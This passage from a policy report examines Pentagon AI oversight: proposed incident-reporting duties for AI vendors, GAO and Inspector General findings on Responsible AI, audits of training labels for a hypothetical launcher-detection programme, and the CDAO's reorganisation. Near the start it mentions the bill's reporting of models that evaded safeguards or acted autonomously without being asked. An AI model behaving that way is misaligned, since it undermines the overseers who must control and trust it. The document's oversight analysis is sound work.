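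Companies would have to tell the department about their security practices, who can access their models, and any theft or sabotage of models or data. They would also report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being asked to. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

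The seven days start when the company discovers that a problem is material. A company could take a month to reach that conclusion and still report on time, so the department's rules would need to define "material" precisely.

The bill would give the department more information about the vendors it depends on most. But it focuses on security, and the reporting duties Vincent describes do not include a list of training sources or a measure of label quality. A vendor could report every attempted theft without revealing whether its model had been trained on the launcher programme's test images. The programme's contractor would probably also be exempt, because the whole programme has only $40 million a year.

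The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the bill by then, alone or as part of another law, the senators will have to introduce it again.

### What committees can learn from a report

Committee staffs are far smaller than the department, and they normally receive documents about datasets rather than the data. If a report gives only the launcher programme's overall label accuracy of 98%, an aide has to know to ask for the accuracy on launchers alone.

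Classification keeps out many people who could help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the full Senate Armed Services Committee and all but one of its subcommittees met in closed session to write the committee's fiscal 2026 bill. There are good reasons to discuss weapons in private, but an outside imagery expert can't point out a condition missing from a classified annex.

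Reports have also become easier to write. Vincent notes the department's plans to offer GenAI.mil, its generative AI tool, to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. An official could use such a tool to draft a polished report on a dataset that nobody had examined. Using AI for the wording is harmless if people have done the checks, so committees should ask for the counts behind a report and the name of the person who did the counting.

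### Whether reporting slows fielding

The case against more reporting is that it takes staff away from building and fielding systems. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress shares some of this concern, and in Section 1513 it orders the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of better security.

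In the House's May draft, the proposals on incidents, rapid deployment and the use of force would together require more than 20 reports and briefings by the end of 2032. If one report took three people two weeks, or 240 hours, they could have labelled 7,200 images in the same time. Labelling would be a better use of those hours if nobody in Congress reads the report.

But few of these duties would delay a programme. The department can use a weapon before it notifies Congress of a waiver, and it can keep developing models while it writes a report on security. The main exception is the House's incident programme, which in department-wide cases would require proof of a correction before use could continue. That rule is meant to cause delay, which is reasonable when a system is missing most of its targets.

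Congress could reduce the work its requests create by asking for records that a well-run programme already keeps, such as its data card. Sending the launcher programme's card to the committees would take minutes. If the card also gave the number of images from each condition, an aide could see from the winter forest row that the programme had almost no winter forest images to train on.

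## Auditing whether the rules were followed

A congressional aide who reads the launcher programme's data card has to trust whoever filled it in, but an auditor can compare the card with the records behind it and with the images. GAO and the department's Inspector General audit the department, and the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own audit offices.

### What an auditor would ask for

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* lists the documents that auditors should collect for each good practice, what to look for in them and whom to interview. For training data, auditors collect provenance records, assessments of the data's reliability, a history of corrections and samples of the data. They then calculate their own statistics from the samples to check the programme's assessment. The framework covers every kind of government AI, so the table adapts it to the launcher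 programme and adds a data sign-off and a log of waivers.

| Record | What the auditor checks | What a missing record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Whether each image has a source, sensor, date and place | The programme can't show that it may use the images, or that its "winter" images come from winter |
| Labelling guide, in all its versions | Whether analysts followed the version in force at the time | Analysts made up their own rules, so "launcher" may mean different things in different batches |
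| Inspection results | Sample size, errors among launchers, and corrections | Nobody inspected the labels, or somebody did and disliked the result |
| Signed dataset decision | Name, date, dataset version and permitted use | Engineers trained the model before anyone took responsibility for the data |
| Proof that test data stayed apart | How testers split the images, and who has opened the test set | The model may have trained on test images, so its score may be too high |
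| Waiver log | Which requirements officials dropped, who approved it and when the exception ends | Staff skipped requirements informally, or a temporary exception became permanent |

A missing record is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't prove that the data are bad, because a careful team might label every image correctly without a written guide. The auditor could check by having two of the programme's analysts separately label 100 difficult images of tarpaulins and cranes. If they disagree on 20, the lack of a guide has probably affected the whole dataset.

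A complete file can also hide a problem. Suppose the signer approved version 3 on 4 May and the reviewer finished inspecting it on 20 May. Each document looks fine on its own, but the signer can't have seen the reviewer's final results.

Auditors can test provenance records in two directions. They might pick 59 images at random and trace each one back to a drone flight or satellite purchase. If all 59 have good records, the auditors can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the images in the collection lack them. Testers use the same calculation for launchers. Auditors can then start from the flight log and look for the images in the collection. They might find that the contractor threw away 40 passes over snowy forest because the pictures were hard to label.

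The auditors should also check some labels themselves. The programme's reviewer found 6 errors in 300 images, which put the true error rate between about 0.9% and 4.3%. If the auditors find 24 errors in their own random sample of 300, the range is about 5% to 12%. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewer may have been too lenient, or someone may have changed the labels after the inspection. To tell which, the auditors need the version record and help from an imagery expert who doesn't work for the programme.

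An auditor can check that test data stayed separate from training data by comparing the files' digital fingerprints to find duplicates, then comparing sites and dates to find near-copies. GAO's framework includes a question about whether the training and test data represent the conditions of use, and what the programme assumed about those conditions. An auditor who asks it could discover the lack of winter forest images even if every record is in order.

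According to the framework, contracts with AI vendors should give the government enough access to data, models and their settings for auditing. If the launcher contract lacks such a clause and doesn't require the vendor to deliver the labels, the auditor may be able to examine only the finished model.

GAO used 11 practices from the framework to examine a Department of Homeland Security cybersecurity application that detects personal information. The department had fully carried out four and partly carried out five, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*. It had not documented where the data came from or assessed their reliability, which were the other two practices. The department therefore had little basis for ruling out mistakes by the application, though GAO's findings don't show that it made any.

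### What counts as a rule

An auditor also needs to know which requirements bind the programme. The Defense Department's general standard, Responsible AI, rests on the 2020 ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A May 2021 memorandum from the Deputy Secretary added six "tenets", broad commitments on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan then divided the work into 64 tasks for offices across the department.

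Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 study of Responsible AI, said the department had signalled that people should follow the tenets. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An auditor can therefore report that the launcher programme ignored the tenets, but would need a contract, directive or law to show that it broke a binding rule on labels.

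### GAO's survey of ten uses of AI

GAO did the study because a Senate committee report on the fiscal 2025 authorization bill called for a review of how the department carries out its Responsible AI guidance. It surveyed ten components about one use of AI each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, NGA, Defense Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition, which is similar to what the launcher system does.

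| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the system | Four respondents said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven components had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

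The three "don't know" answers are worrying for anyone planning new data. If nobody counts the launchers the fielded system misses, programme staff won't know they need pictures of a new camouflage. The system could get much worse from summer to winter before anyone noticed.

The four answers about requirements are harder to interpret. A launcher programme could have a strict limit on label errors that nobody had linked to the tenets, so its respondent might truthfully answer "none". Another programme might cite the tenets in its requirements and still have very inaccurate labels. Czyz also told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which could explain some of the missing requirements, though that is also the cheapest time to add them.

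*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes two responses that directly concern data. In one, the Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, which would limit an audit of the launcher programme if it bought such a model.

In the second response, the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If the launcher programme's winter images are classified, its analysts can still work through the CDAO's voluntary Toolkit questions on paper. But software that flags suspicious labels has to run where the images are, so classified images would get the least help from it, even though they are the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

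Each complaint came from one component, and neither includes an error rate. The survey shows that these gaps exist, but GAO cautioned that its results can't be generalised to the whole department. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Even if GAO had chosen its ten uses at random, four "none" answers would have been consistent with a true share of about 17% to 69%.

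The survey also ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy directed the department to move faster. The answers therefore reveal little about what the strategy changed, although GAO updated its summaries of the ten uses to March 2026.

### Three staff, 64 tasks and a council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, develops assessment tools and guidance for the rest of the department. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three had been filled, and CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. There are 378 reported uses of AI, or 126 per staff member, compared with about 38 if all ten posts were filled. Three people can't give close help to many of these systems, although the division was never meant to inspect every one.

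Respondents told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply the guidelines. GAO had already recommended that the department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open in GAO's September 2025 update, and the department had provided no new information.

CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan as incomplete, so about 55% were finished nearly four years after the plan came out. The department's target for the end of fiscal 2025 was 76%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post about the study.

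The percentage counts all tasks equally, though they differ greatly. One of the first tasks that components finished was appointing people to lead their Responsible AI work. An appointment can help, but it doesn't immediately improve the launcher programme's labels. Bureaucracy Times adds that GAO found the CDAO was counting completed tasks without having developed measures of Responsible AI itself.

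The Responsible AI Working Council is supposed to help components share solutions. The department set it up as a permanent group in May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while building their own oversight structure.

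If the Navy had already learned how to label half-covered vehicles, the launcher programme might have found out at a meeting, or by contacting the Navy directly if it knew whom to ask. The council has resumed, but it still has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

### The Inspector General's earlier findings

Some of these problems predate the survey. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that basic AI governance policies were late. The CDAO's founding directive, which was to define its duties, had been due on 1 June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials attributed the delay to the amount of coordination required and a shortage of policy staff.

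Evaluators also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned responsibilities to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022. The draft policies would have replaced or cancelled only six of them. A launcher programme that followed one of the remaining documents might have sent its questions about data to an office that no longer existed. The CDAO made some progress during the evaluation by taking over two department instructions on data sharing from the Chief Information Officer.

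The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it disputed part of the finding. It said it had already emailed data leaders, on 12 March 2023, guidance for carrying out the department's November 2023 AI strategy. That date is nearly eight months before the strategy came out, so the year should probably be 2024. The CDAO conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI, but blamed separate organisations that did not work together. The evaluators replied that they had no evidence for that explanation.

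The evaluation reveals little about the quality of the department's data. The Inspector General originally planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI as well, but dropped that part to concentrate on strategy and policy. This was reasonable, since an auditor needs to know who is responsible before judging whether they did the job. But it meant that nobody was then checking purchases for missing labels or unclear data rights.

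The department has since issued the CDAO's founding directive, which GAO cites in its October 2026 study. In July 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General started a follow-up on AI recommendations that were still open, including those from 2024.

### Moving the CDAO

On 14 August 2025, the last day of GAO's survey, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg transferred direct supervision of the CDAO from himself to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion" and sets out the arguments on both sides.

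Feinberg argued in his memorandum that putting AI strategy, development and use under one official would get systems to users faster. He also promised clearer long-term responsibility for the department's main AI platforms and closer links between researchers and the people who deploy their work. The arrangement could help the launcher programme if the same under secretary oversaw research on a new satellite sensor and could persuade a data owner to release the sensor's first images.

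Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, thought the force would take the move as a sign that AI "isn't a priority". A similar concern arose over the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported to the same under secretary. Senior defence officials reportedly said this had reduced the unit's influence, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the Secretary.

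Shanahan's prediction looks weak for AI in general, because five months after the move, the January strategy gave the CDAO power to order the release of data from across the department. The prediction looks stronger for the review of AI, since CDAO officials cited restructuring after the move as a reason for not filling the Responsible AI posts. The move may have made it easier to obtain data but harder to get help checking them. But some of those posts may have been empty beforehand, so the move may not explain every vacancy.

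The office has changed again since GAO finished its work. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that the leadership page on the office's website now lists only two people, and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Government auditors can still demand that name, but an outside researcher, or a contractor's employee who has found bad labels, may not know whom to contact.

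### The case for less review

The department agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the study came out. That is too soon to judge whether it will follow through, but the department didn't answer NPR's question about when it would act.

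Hegseth has argued that the department already has too much process. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. The complaint has some merit. If a council took four months to approve the launcher programme's labelling guide, the programme could miss a winter, and troops would go without a tool that might have found real launchers.

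The department's own 2022 plan instead presented Responsible AI, including review, as a way to speed adoption, because troops who trust a system will use it sooner. This is plausible for a launcher detector, since analysts who have seen it fail twice in the snow may ignore its next ten warnings. But a review builds justified trust only if it finds such failures before analysts do.

### What either side can show about outcomes

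Supporters of faster adoption point to how many people use AI and how much time it saves. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees the CDAO, said in June 2026 that use of commercial AI tools had grown from 80,000 personnel in December 2025 to 1.5 million. He also said AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, noted that the quality of the work was unclear. Another official said his team had called an AI-generated report its best in five years, but he didn't identify the report, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

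Those figures may reflect a real saving, especially since the department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. But they don't show whether a targeting system works better when its builders skip a label check.

Supporters of review have a similar problem, because GAO's findings don't show that programmes with more oversight have fewer wrong labels or miss fewer targets. GAO counted staff, tasks, meetings and oversight bodies, and found that the department isn't doing what it said it would do. The Air Force's 2021 targeting experiment is closer to the right kind of evidence, but it is one case, and it supports testing on new data more than it supports having a council.

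The department could choose at random which programmes get an independent label check, then compare the two groups' results and how long the programmes took. Simply comparing programmes with and without good records would be misleading, because well-run programmes probably keep better records and also hire better engineers, so their models might do well even if the records made no difference. Even with random selection, a modest benefit would be hard to tell from chance with only ten programmes in each group.

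The launcher programme could get an answer more cheaply on its own. It could train one model on its labels from before expert review and another on the corrected labels, then test both on 100 launchers at sites neither model had seen. Suppose the first finds 82 and the second finds 91. The programme would repeat the comparison with more launchers, because a gap of nine in 100 could be luck. If the gap held and the review had taken six weeks, commanders could decide whether finding nine more launchers in every hundred was worth the delay.
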